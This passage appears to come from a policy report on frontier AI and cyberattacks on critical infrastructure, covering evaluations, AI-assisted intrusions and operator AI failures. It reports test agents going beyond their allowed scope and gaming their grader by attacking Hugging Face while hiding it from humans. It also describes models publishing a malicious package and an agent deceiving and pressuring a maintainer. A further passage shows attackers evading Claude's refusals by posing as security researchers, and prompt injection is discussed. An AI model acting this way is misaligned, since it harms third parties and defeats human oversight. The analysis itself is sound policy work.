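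Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but said it didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly finds. He expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027.

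### Time horizons

AISI also uses a set of short, self-contained hacking problems to track how long a task a model can complete. It measures each problem's length by the time a human expert would need, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself may take more or less time.

To describe the trend, AISI fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

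horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t / d),

where d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, which means that the horizon grows almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research organisation METR's data on software engineering, a related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the speed of the trend doesn't depend on AISI's tasks alone.

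Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the curve predicted, but it is unclear by how much. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When a model solves nearly every task, AISI can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to 80 per cent, so the upper limit of the estimate is very uncertain. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks. Across the whole set, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

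AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a cap low enough to keep old and new models comparable. Results under this cap understate what a model can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. Without the cap, models succeed at the short tasks so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens and expects that larger budgets would raise scores further. The published horizons are therefore best read as a measure of how quickly models improve under fixed conditions. They are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do, and they don't measure skill with industrial equipment.

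### The Frenos study of attack plans

In October 2026 Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, published a test of ten AI models' ability to plan attacks on systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution. The headline figure of 16,980 tests makes the study sound larger than it is, because 13,884 of them were individual decisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Another 576 were simulated runs, and 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

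Press accounts differed on which models did well. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, wrote that three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, while three "at the frontier" succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that the most advanced models did badly. Yeni Şafak called the three successful models "top commercial" models and didn't describe the weaker group.

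Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the scores for the six frontier models and four open-weight models that Frenos tested. Three of the frontier models succeeded, scoring 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent, while the other three scored 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. Two of the open-weight models were from the United States and two were from abroad. The best foreign one scored 36.2 per cent, higher than three of the frontier models, and the best American one scored 5.2 per cent.

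Frenos did not name the models, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. The three that scored lowest may have been older, less capable or more inclined to refuse. Yeni Şafak linked the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in their safeguards, but that seems backwards, because effective safeguards would lower a commercial model's score.

Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions open to them and the goal, and they had to connect these into a workable sequence. Even with this much help, some plans left out essential steps or relied on access the attacker didn't have. Frenos stressed that the study didn't show a model finding a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. However, the researchers used a simple scaffold, and Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, told Sabin that a better one could have raised the scores.

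Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack routes that a model got right at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. The two can be far apart. Suppose that a model has a 30 per cent chance of success each time it tries a route. After five independent tries, the chance that it has succeeded at least once is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

So a model with a consistency of 30 per cent can have a coverage of 83 per cent. Consistency matters more to an attacker who gets one chance at a real plant, unless they can discard bad plans first, in which case coverage matters more. Discarding bad plans takes expertise or a good simulator, so an expert would benefit more than a beginner from a model that is mediocre at planning.

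### Tests on real controllers

Two companies tested models on physical industrial equipment in the autumn of 2026, with very different results.

Forescout, a security company, used Claude to adapt a working attack on one PLC to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. The adapted attack let the researchers run their own code on the device without a password. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported the test on 1 September as evidence that Claude could help hackers target PLCs that water utilities and other industries use.

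Claude needed a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied technical context and switched to a stronger model partway through. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. For the purposes of a developer duty, the uplift for an expert could therefore have been zero or negative. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were also much less capable than the leading models by the time the results came out, so the test is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

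Most of the difficulty lay in one problem specific to the device. After Claude and the researcher solved it, Claude produced two working variants of the attack in 12 minutes. Forescout worries that if AI models learn to solve such problems without human help, attackers could easily repeat the process across many kinds of PLC, whose differences now give plants some protection.

Forescout then asked Claude to extend the attack, and one attempt accidentally disabled the PLC permanently. Forescout thinks an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller. The accident is one piece of evidence for that view, which applies equally to a utility that lets an AI agent maintain its controllers.

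Booz Allen's test, published on 6 October, gave the models more freedom and produced more alarming results. The company built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported that the models met all eight objectives. The models were given only the network addresses that belonged to the test. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

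In another run, a model took over a control-room display. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder who controlled that gateway could send commands and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. This is serious for a plant that relies on staff to notice trouble, because to notice it they would have to distrust their screens and go and check a gauge.

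The models also moved the robotic arm, without damaging anything. This is the clearest case in these tests of a model deliberately causing a physical effect. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the model first mapped the arm's safety zones and limits of movement, then made a controlled movement. An attacker who wanted to break the arm would need the same knowledge of its limits, so the test came closer to physical damage than the movement alone suggests.

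People approved each potentially dangerous action in advance, which weakens the claim that the models acted autonomously. An approver can catch the kind of error that destroyed Forescout's PLC. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models or blocked particular actions, and a local setting on one motor prevented a remote start, although the models often found another route. Booz Allen called its findings preliminary.

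### What the tests leave out

The tests differed in how much they supplied in advance, and this largely determines what each one can show.

| Test | Supplied in advance | Ability measured | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Network access | Execution on an office network | None |
| Cooling Tower | Network access | Execution on an office network and simulated controls | Simulated only |
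| Zero Energy | Network access | Execution on a hardened office network | None |
| Time-horizon tasks | A self-contained target | Execution of single skills | None |
| Frenos | Target details, access, possible actions, goal | Planning | None |
| Forescout | A working attack on a similar device; expert help | Assisted execution on one PLC | PLC disabled by accident |
| Booz Allen | Network boundaries; human approval of risky actions | Execution on real equipment | Controlled movement of an arm |

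The absence of defenders is probably the biggest gap. The models that completed The Last Ones faced no one who could notice them and no penalty for setting off alarms, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting through all of them would be

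0.95^32 ≈ 0.19.

With a 2 per cent chance of detection at each step, the chance of completing the attack undetected would be about 52 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance it would be about 3 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, and some are much easier to detect than others, but even mediocre monitoring has a better chance of catching an attack that takes many steps. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond, and a night shift that has a fair chance of noticing a 15-hour intrusion has very little chance of stopping one that takes 16 minutes.

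But many small utilities have no security team either, so a test range without defenders is fairly realistic for a town with one part-time IT contractor. AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks is less reassuring for such a town than for a national grid operator.

Giving the AI access in advance has a similar effect. AISI's test attacks begin on a machine that can already reach the target network, so the AI doesn't have to break in. An attacker may never gain that access at a plant whose control systems are well isolated. The water utilities attacked in July 2026 had PLCs connected directly to the internet, so this head start would have made little difference there.

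Giving a model information about the target helps it more, especially in the Frenos study, because understanding the plant is a large part of the difficulty of a physical attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argued that a shortage of this knowledge has limited such attacks, and that a model supplies it if it can pick out an industrial gateway on a network map and explain why it matters. Booz Allen's models did something similar without documents. Even so, recognising a controller is much easier than knowing which pressure would burst a particular town's pipes. Testing for that second kind of knowledge would require a running process, independent shutdowns, staff who could switch to manual control, and permission to damage equipment.

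None of the tests compared attackers who had a model with similar attackers who had only other tools, so none of them measured uplift properly. AISI said that Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human. Tests of models working alone are better evidence about unauthorised agents, which act without a human attacker. They are indirect evidence about assisted attacks, and could understate or overstate how much a model helps, because a skilled person might get a stalled model working again or might have managed just as well without it.

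AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. This is the right way to assess a stolen model or an agent that misbehaves inside the developer's laboratory. It is nearly right for open-weight models too, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests and the refusals barely hindered the work. For a closed model with its safeguards on, the results are an upper limit on misuse at the budgets tested. How far real misuse falls below that limit depends on how well the safeguards hold.

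Frenos, Forescout and Booz Allen all sell security services and gain if utilities are worried, though this doesn't make their results false. Forescout published several findings that made its own demonstration look less impressive, which is a reason to trust it. Frenos and Booz Allen withheld the names of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or ask the right developer to respond. AISI has nothing to sell and names the models it tests, although it relies on developers for early access. For a law that places duties on particular developers, a result for a named model is far more useful than a higher score for an unnamed one.

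## Real intrusions involving AI

Real intrusions are a better guide than laboratory tests to what people have managed to do with AI, because the tests mostly leave out defenders and usually start the attacker inside the network. But few cases are public, and outsiders know most of them only through the company that reported them. None offers good evidence that an AI system, or a person using one, gained control of operational technology (OT). The closest an attacker came was at a water utility in northern Mexico.

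### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole their data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February and asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos analysts studied more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

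The attacker wanted data, and Dragos found no sign that they had set out to reach operational technology (OT) or knew much about it. They used two commercial AI services. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and deployed the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data into structured reports in Spanish. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* identifies the products as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GPT-4.1, an old model by then.

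The largest tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving from one machine to another. Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed. The techniques were all publicly available, and Dragos didn't consider them sophisticated. But the speed impressed its analysts, because tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop were ready in hours.

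The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that passes data between plant equipment and office computers, together with software for monitoring and controlling that equipment. The attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, but Claude classified the server as valuable because of its link to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Recognising the server's value probably took little more than knowing what vNode was for, which the manufacturer explains in public documents, but an intruder looking for government records might never have looked it up.

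The gateway had a login page that asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and others tailored to the victim, and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data, and Dragos found no evidence that they had reached a control system or could see what the plant was doing.

Dragos concluded that AI made OT more visible to an attacker who was already inside the office network and had no OT expertise, but that the models supplied no new capability for attacking industrial systems. Either conclusion is misleading without the other. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, took a similar view in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It warned that more attackers could now target OT and that utilities would have less time to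 react after a breach, but described AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

The attacker's own files support the conclusion about visibility well, but they support only a narrow conclusion about capability. Claude never got past the login page, so the intrusion doesn't show what it would have done with a pump controller. The intrusion also took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and in Booz Allen's laboratory tests that autumn, models did act on real industrial equipment. Monterrey is good evidence of what one inexperienced attacker did with the models available in January 2026, but it is weak evidence of what such an attacker could do a year later.

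The case leaves open whether the operator or the developer was better placed to prevent harm. A password that Claude couldn't guess was enough to stop it, and the utility was responsible for choosing that password. Yet the gateway seems to have become a target only because Claude suggested it. Anthropic could in principle train a model not to volunteer industrial targets, though a legitimate security tester would want that suggestion. According to SC Media, Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, but the attackers got round this by claiming to be doing authorised security research.

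The size of the wider campaign is less certain than the events at the utility. Gambit counted nine government agencies, while the landing page for Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations plus the utility. Trend Micro, another security company, found six government victims in leaked conversations that covered only nine days. These counts may be compatible, since they cover different periods and perhaps use different definitions of a victim. Gambit's figure of 195 million stolen identities and tax records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach.

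### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The people behind an earlier operation were more skilled. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic said it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September. It concluded with high confidence that the users belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Finance and chemicals are both on the US list of critical infrastructure sectors. But Anthropic did not name the victims, and it described spying and data theft, with no attempt to attack industrial controls.

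People chose the targets and built a framework that broke the operation into small tasks, each of which looked harmless out of context. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

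That percentage measures labour, so it understates the role of whoever picks the victim and approves the theft. Those choices take little labour but matter most. Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

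Security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical indicators that would let others look for the same intruders and check its account. The criticism is reasonable. Anthropic could read the group's conversations with Claude, so it is the best available source, but outsiders can't read them and have to take its word for most of the details.

The campaign is nonetheless one of the better arguments for giving developers some duties. Anthropic found the operation by watching how customers used its model, then banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Each victim could see only its own network traffic, so it would have struggled to tell that the same intruders were targeting 30 organisations.

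### The July 2026 campaign against Taiwan

In August 2026 many outlets reported that AI agents had broken into Taiwan's government, its nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The primary source is a report by Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, which briefed the Financial Times before publishing its findings on its blog. Dream had found a 160-megabyte archive of the attackers' working files left exposed online. The company described a four-day operation that compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

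There is good evidence of an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan's government. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, reported for Reuters that the Ministry of Digital Affairs had confirmed it. The ministry said its own monitoring units detected the attack in July and its cybersecurity institute began issuing warnings on 20 July, more than three weeks before Dream's report. It traced the attack to an overseas source and didn't mention China. Notes in the archive were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, but Dream didn't attribute the attack to any group.

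The claim that matters most for critical infrastructure is much weaker. Blanchard and Satter wrote that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. A scan probes a system from outside to see what responds and whether it has known weaknesses, and public agencies receive such scans constantly. The business magazine Inc. Russia noted that Dream gave no evidence that the agents broke into either the agency or the energy companies.

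Other accounts used stronger words for what seem to be the same facts. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* said the operation expanded to "reach" the agency and the companies. Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) said it "moved into" them. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade article, said the attackers had compromised them all. None of these accounts offers evidence beyond Dream's. The safest reading is that the agents looked for a way into the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Nobody has shown that they found one. Even if they did get in, they could have reached only a website or an office network.

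Dream is also the only source for its figures, because it declined to share the archive with Reuters. It has a commercial interest in the story too. The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026) reported in September that Dream had raised $260 million in June at a valuation of $3 billion. These are reasons to be careful with details that only Dream has seen, though the ministry's statement makes it very unlikely that Dream invented anything.

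How much the agents did alone is also disputed. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reported that experts believed this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. The ministry described a hybrid of manual work and help from AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator had chosen the target and set the objective. Denis Kuvshinov of the Russian security firm Positive Technologies proposed a better test, which is whether a person made any decisions after the system started, such as which flaw to use or which server to attack next. Other researchers might be able to answer that question if they could read the archive.

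The agents' methods were ordinary. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, as saying the agents "invented nothing new". They got in through weaknesses such as exposed test systems, faulty login checks and passwords that contained employees' ID numbers. Up to eight agents worked at once, over 12 waves, and when one approach failed they tried another. A human team could have done the same, but would have needed more people or more time.

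Dream couldn't identify the model used in this campaign, according to Inc. Russia, and that is the most important missing fact for the question of developer duties. The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source projects for building agents, either of which can run on a commercial or an open-weight model. TechRadar wrote that the attack used eight open-source AI models, but it appears to have confused models with agents. The attackers disguised their requests as a security test, which suggests that the model would otherwise have refused them. The developer of a commercial service would have had a chance to notice the attack, but nobody would have had that chance if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

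According to Inc. Russia, researchers at the South Korean firm Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, runs AI models locally so that its data never passes through an outside AI service.

### An AI-written script for industrial devices

In mid-August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script to attack a device common in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported that the same device had played a key role in that summer's attacks on US water systems. This is the most direct link yet between AI and those attacks, but it doesn't show that the people who locked Braham out of its treatment plant in July used that script, or any AI.

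The warning fits Dragos's conclusions fairly well. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. AI reduces that work, though an attacker needs little help to break into a controller that still has its factory password.

### Agents that attacked without authority

People chose the victims in Mexico and Taiwan. In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The best-documented cases happened during tests meant to measure hacking ability safely.

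OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation in which they should have been isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

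According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information they could use to trick the program that was automatically grading them. They divided the attack into eight workstreams. Some agents questioned what they were doing, and some recognised that OpenAI hadn't intended the attack, but none alerted a human. When one proposed writing politely to the owner of a dataset they wanted, another told it not to.

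Whether the breach affected critical infrastructure depends on how broadly one reads the law. Information technology is one of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, and a company that hosts models for many others might qualify. But Hugging Face does not supply water or power, and the agents did not reach any operational technology (OT). Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. This sequence should worry anyone who expects developers to know what their agents are doing. The attack might have stayed unexplained for longer if Hugging Face had been slower to notice it.

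Anthropic itself disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during incorrectly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents dated back to April, up to about three months before the disclosure. It is unclear whether any of the three organisations runs an infrastructure service. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. An agent that releases code publicly doesn't control who installs it, so it could reach a utility without targeting one.

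AISI, which develops no models, also had trouble with agents. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing people to support its request and pressuring the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm and reported no contact with infrastructure.

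AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and published its findings by early August. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so the share of bad runs is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see. Some runs were also misconfigured in ways that may have made the task harder. But some agents broke the rules even when a permitted route to the answer was available.

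A duty on developers to contain their agents would have applied directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have applied to AISI only if the law also covered outside testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raised monitoring and disclosure standards as open questions for policymakers and developers.

The implications of these incidents for power and water are less clear, since none of the agents is known to have looked for a power or water plant. But at Monterrey, Claude identified an industrial gateway that nobody had asked it to find, and at Hugging Face, agents attacked a third party because they inferred that it held something useful. An agent that behaved in both ways could end up inside a utility while pursuing an unrelated task, although this hasn't happened in any known case.

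### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who set the goal | What the models contributed | Was OT reached? | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | People, probably working for China | Most of the technical work | None reported | None reported |
| Monterrey, 2026 | An unknown attacker; Claude suggested the OT target | Planning, tools, data analysis | No; password guesses failed | None |
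| Taiwan, 2026 | An unidentified operator | Reconnaissance and intrusion, with some manual work | No evidence of it | None reported |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI set a test; the agents chose the victim | The whole attack | No | None |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Anthropic set tests; the models went outside them | Intrusions and a malicious package | None reported | None reported |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | AISI set a challenge; agents chose real targets | Deception and malicious code | No | None |

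Models did a large share of the work in every case, and none of the cases had a known physical effect. But most of the attackers weren't trying to cause one. The spies wanted secrets, the Monterrey intruder wanted records, and the agents were carrying out a task. The empty right-hand column is therefore only weak evidence that a saboteur with the same tools would fail. Monterrey is the only clear attempt on OT in the table. It failed, but one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate.

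The known weaknesses and the defences that held were all familiar. The agents got into Taiwan's systems through bad passwords and careless settings. At Monterrey a password was enough to protect the gateway, and an attentive volunteer kept malicious code out of the open-source project. These cases support spending money on operators' basic security. They give less support to relying on it alone, since a model can test every login page on a network, which a person might find too tedious, and needs only one that is weak.

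### Why the record is incomplete

Investigators often learned of these cases because an attacker was careless. Dream found an archive left exposed, and Gambit recovered the Monterrey intruder's files. A more careful group leaves less behind, and if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer has a record of that use either. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless attackers and users of commercial models.

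Even a modest chance of staying hidden makes the absence of public cases hard to interpret. Suppose that attackers had used AI to enter OT ten times, and that each intrusion independently had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public as an AI case. The probability of hearing about none of them would be

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

If each intrusion had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that 30 intrusions all stayed hidden would be about 0.001. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against dozens of hidden intrusions but doesn't rule out a few. The 20 per cent figure is only illustrative. Intrusions that cut off a town's water are much more likely to become public than ones that only gain access, although the public may still never learn that AI was involved.

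The companies that publish these accounts choose which ones to publish, and when. Gambit, Dragos and Dream sell protection against attacks like the ones they describe. Dragos deserves more trust than most, because it argued against the most alarming reading of its own case and said it had not seen autonomous attacks on infrastructure in real investigations. A disclosure can make a model developer look responsible and its model look powerful, but it can also invite lawsuits and regulation. Victims have reasons to deny a breach or call it minor.

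Counting published cases is therefore a poor way to measure a trend. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that experts saw hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". AI-assisted attacks are probably becoming more common, since models have improved and become cheaper to run. But investigators have also become much better at looking for signs of AI, and editors have become more interested in what they find, so reports would have increased even if attacks had not.

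Uplift is the hardest thing to establish because it depends on what the same attacker would have done without AI. With only ordinary hacking tools and a search engine, the Monterrey attacker might have taken weeks longer to steal the same records, or might have given up after the first agency. Dragos's comparison of hours with days or weeks draws on experience of how such work usually goes and may well be right, but nobody measured the difference. The spies Anthropic caught probably gained mostly speed and scale, since a state-sponsored group could have hired more people to do the same work.

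Even if a model helped an attacker a great deal, a legal duty on its developer would prevent harm only if the attacker couldn't have switched to another model that was nearly as good. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director quoted by CBINEWS, is more worried about the commodity models already on the market than about frontier ones. If he is right about attackers like the one at Monterrey, stricter rules for the newest closed models would have done little to stop them. The unauthorised agents that attacked Hugging Face are different because they were OpenAI's own, running on its own test, and no rival's model would have attacked in their place if OpenAI had contained them.

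## AI failures inside infrastructure operations

AI can disrupt a service without any attacker or escaped agent, because operators have built it into how they run their plants. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* treats such failures as a separate risk from malicious use. These failures also raise a different legal problem, because much of the AI closest to the pumps and breakers is small, specialised software that a duty on frontier developers wouldn't cover.

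### Where operators use AI

Machine learning software learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions. A demand forecaster, for example, might learn from ten years of weather and meter readings to predict how much water a town will use on a hot Saturday, and it can do nothing else. A large language model (LLM) learns mainly from text and can do many kinds of tasks. The frontier models that broke into test networks in 2026 are LLMs.

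CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance written with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries, says that operators typically use predictive machine learning at every level from sensors up to site-wide supervision. They use LLMs mostly in business networks, where the models may process data exported from the plant.

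| Part of the operation | Examples of AI use | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Their data trains models and reveals unusual readings | Predictive machine learning |
| PLCs | Spotting local anomalies, balancing load, holding a safe state | Small pre-trained predictive models |
| SCADA | Early warning of equipment trouble | Mostly predictive machine learning |
| Site-wide systems, such as the historian | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to staff | Mostly predictive machine learning |
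| Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing plant data, detecting threats | LLMs and agents, among others |

CISA included potential uses alongside established ones, so these examples don't show how common each use is. techUK, a British technology trade association, reports in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that AI already helps energy, water and transport systems to optimise operations, forecast demand and detect anomalies. techUK also asks the government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that no good map exists. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells that monitoring. His claim is hard to check without a map of where operators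 use AI.

Some of these systems affect a service without controlling any equipment. Grid dispatchers, who decide which power stations run, rely on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, and a demand forecast that is too low can leave them without enough generation ready. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a technical report on electricity transmission and distribution, argues that data-centre growth is making grid planning depend less on fairly predictable behaviour and more on a mix of consumer and industrial choices too complex for people to grasp. This complexity gives utilities a reason to use more AI, but it also makes accurate forecasting harder for AI systems.

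A law on frontier developers won't cover a pump maker that trains a small model on vibration readings, however badly the model performs. Sector rules might, and EU law has separate duties for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. An LLM assistant in a control room is different because its behaviour depends partly on the underlying model's developer. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. They may well be right, but that could be true even if operators make little use of frontier models.

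The operator may also know very little about the AI it has. Most UK operators buy AI instead of building it, according to techUK. CISA notes that certain OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function, so a utility could acquire AI unintentionally when it replaces an old controller.

### How an operator's AI fails

CISA's guidance warns about most of the failures that worry engineers, but it cites no real incident in which one of them interrupted a service. The best-documented cases come from forecasting, older kinds of automation and consumer products. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a utility could easily record a model's bad recommendation as an ordinary pump fault until existing incident-reporting systems cover AI, as techUK wants.

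Suppose a water company uses a model to forecast demand and recommend when to fill its tank. The company trained the model on data from ordinary weeks, which included no burst pipes. One night a large pipe bursts, and water flows out of the tank much faster than usual. The model treats the flow as heavy demand and recommends more pumping, which feeds the leak. It may give this advice with its usual confidence, because many models have no reliable way to detect that a situation is new.

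Model drift is a slower version of the same problem, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. A new factory or a replaced pump could cause it. Grid operators faced a sudden case in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns closed offices and many demand forecasts came out too high. Some of the forecasting models used machine learning and others used older statistical methods, but all were fitted to data from before the lockdowns. People were still checking the forecasts, so operators were able to adjust them and keep the power on.

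An attacker can also manipulate the model's inputs. With a predictive model, this means falsifying the sensor readings it receives or corrupting the data it learns from. LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows an instruction contained in text it was only supposed to read, such as an email or a maintenance report. Security researchers have shown this repeatedly in office assistants. The damage at a water plant would depend on the assistant's permissions. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. Under that arrangement, a manipulated assistant couldn't start a pump, though it could still mislead the staff.

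An AI system can cause a failure just by misleading the staff who rely on it. If a system gives good advice every day for a year, staff have less and less reason to check it, and they get no warning on the day it is wrong. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, because the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The navigation system, which contained nothing that anyone would now call AI, switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers trusted it for more than a day and missed the error, even though they had other ways to check their position.

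False alarms cause the opposite problem, since staff learn to ignore a system whose warnings are usually wrong. For example, a model might monitor 1,000 machines, one of which is about to fail. If it catches 95 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy machines, it will raise about 20 false alarms among the 999 healthy machines. Even when it catches the real fault, only about one warning in 21 is genuine. A vendor's accuracy figure can therefore be true for a system that staff will switch off. For this reason, CISA tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real faults occur.

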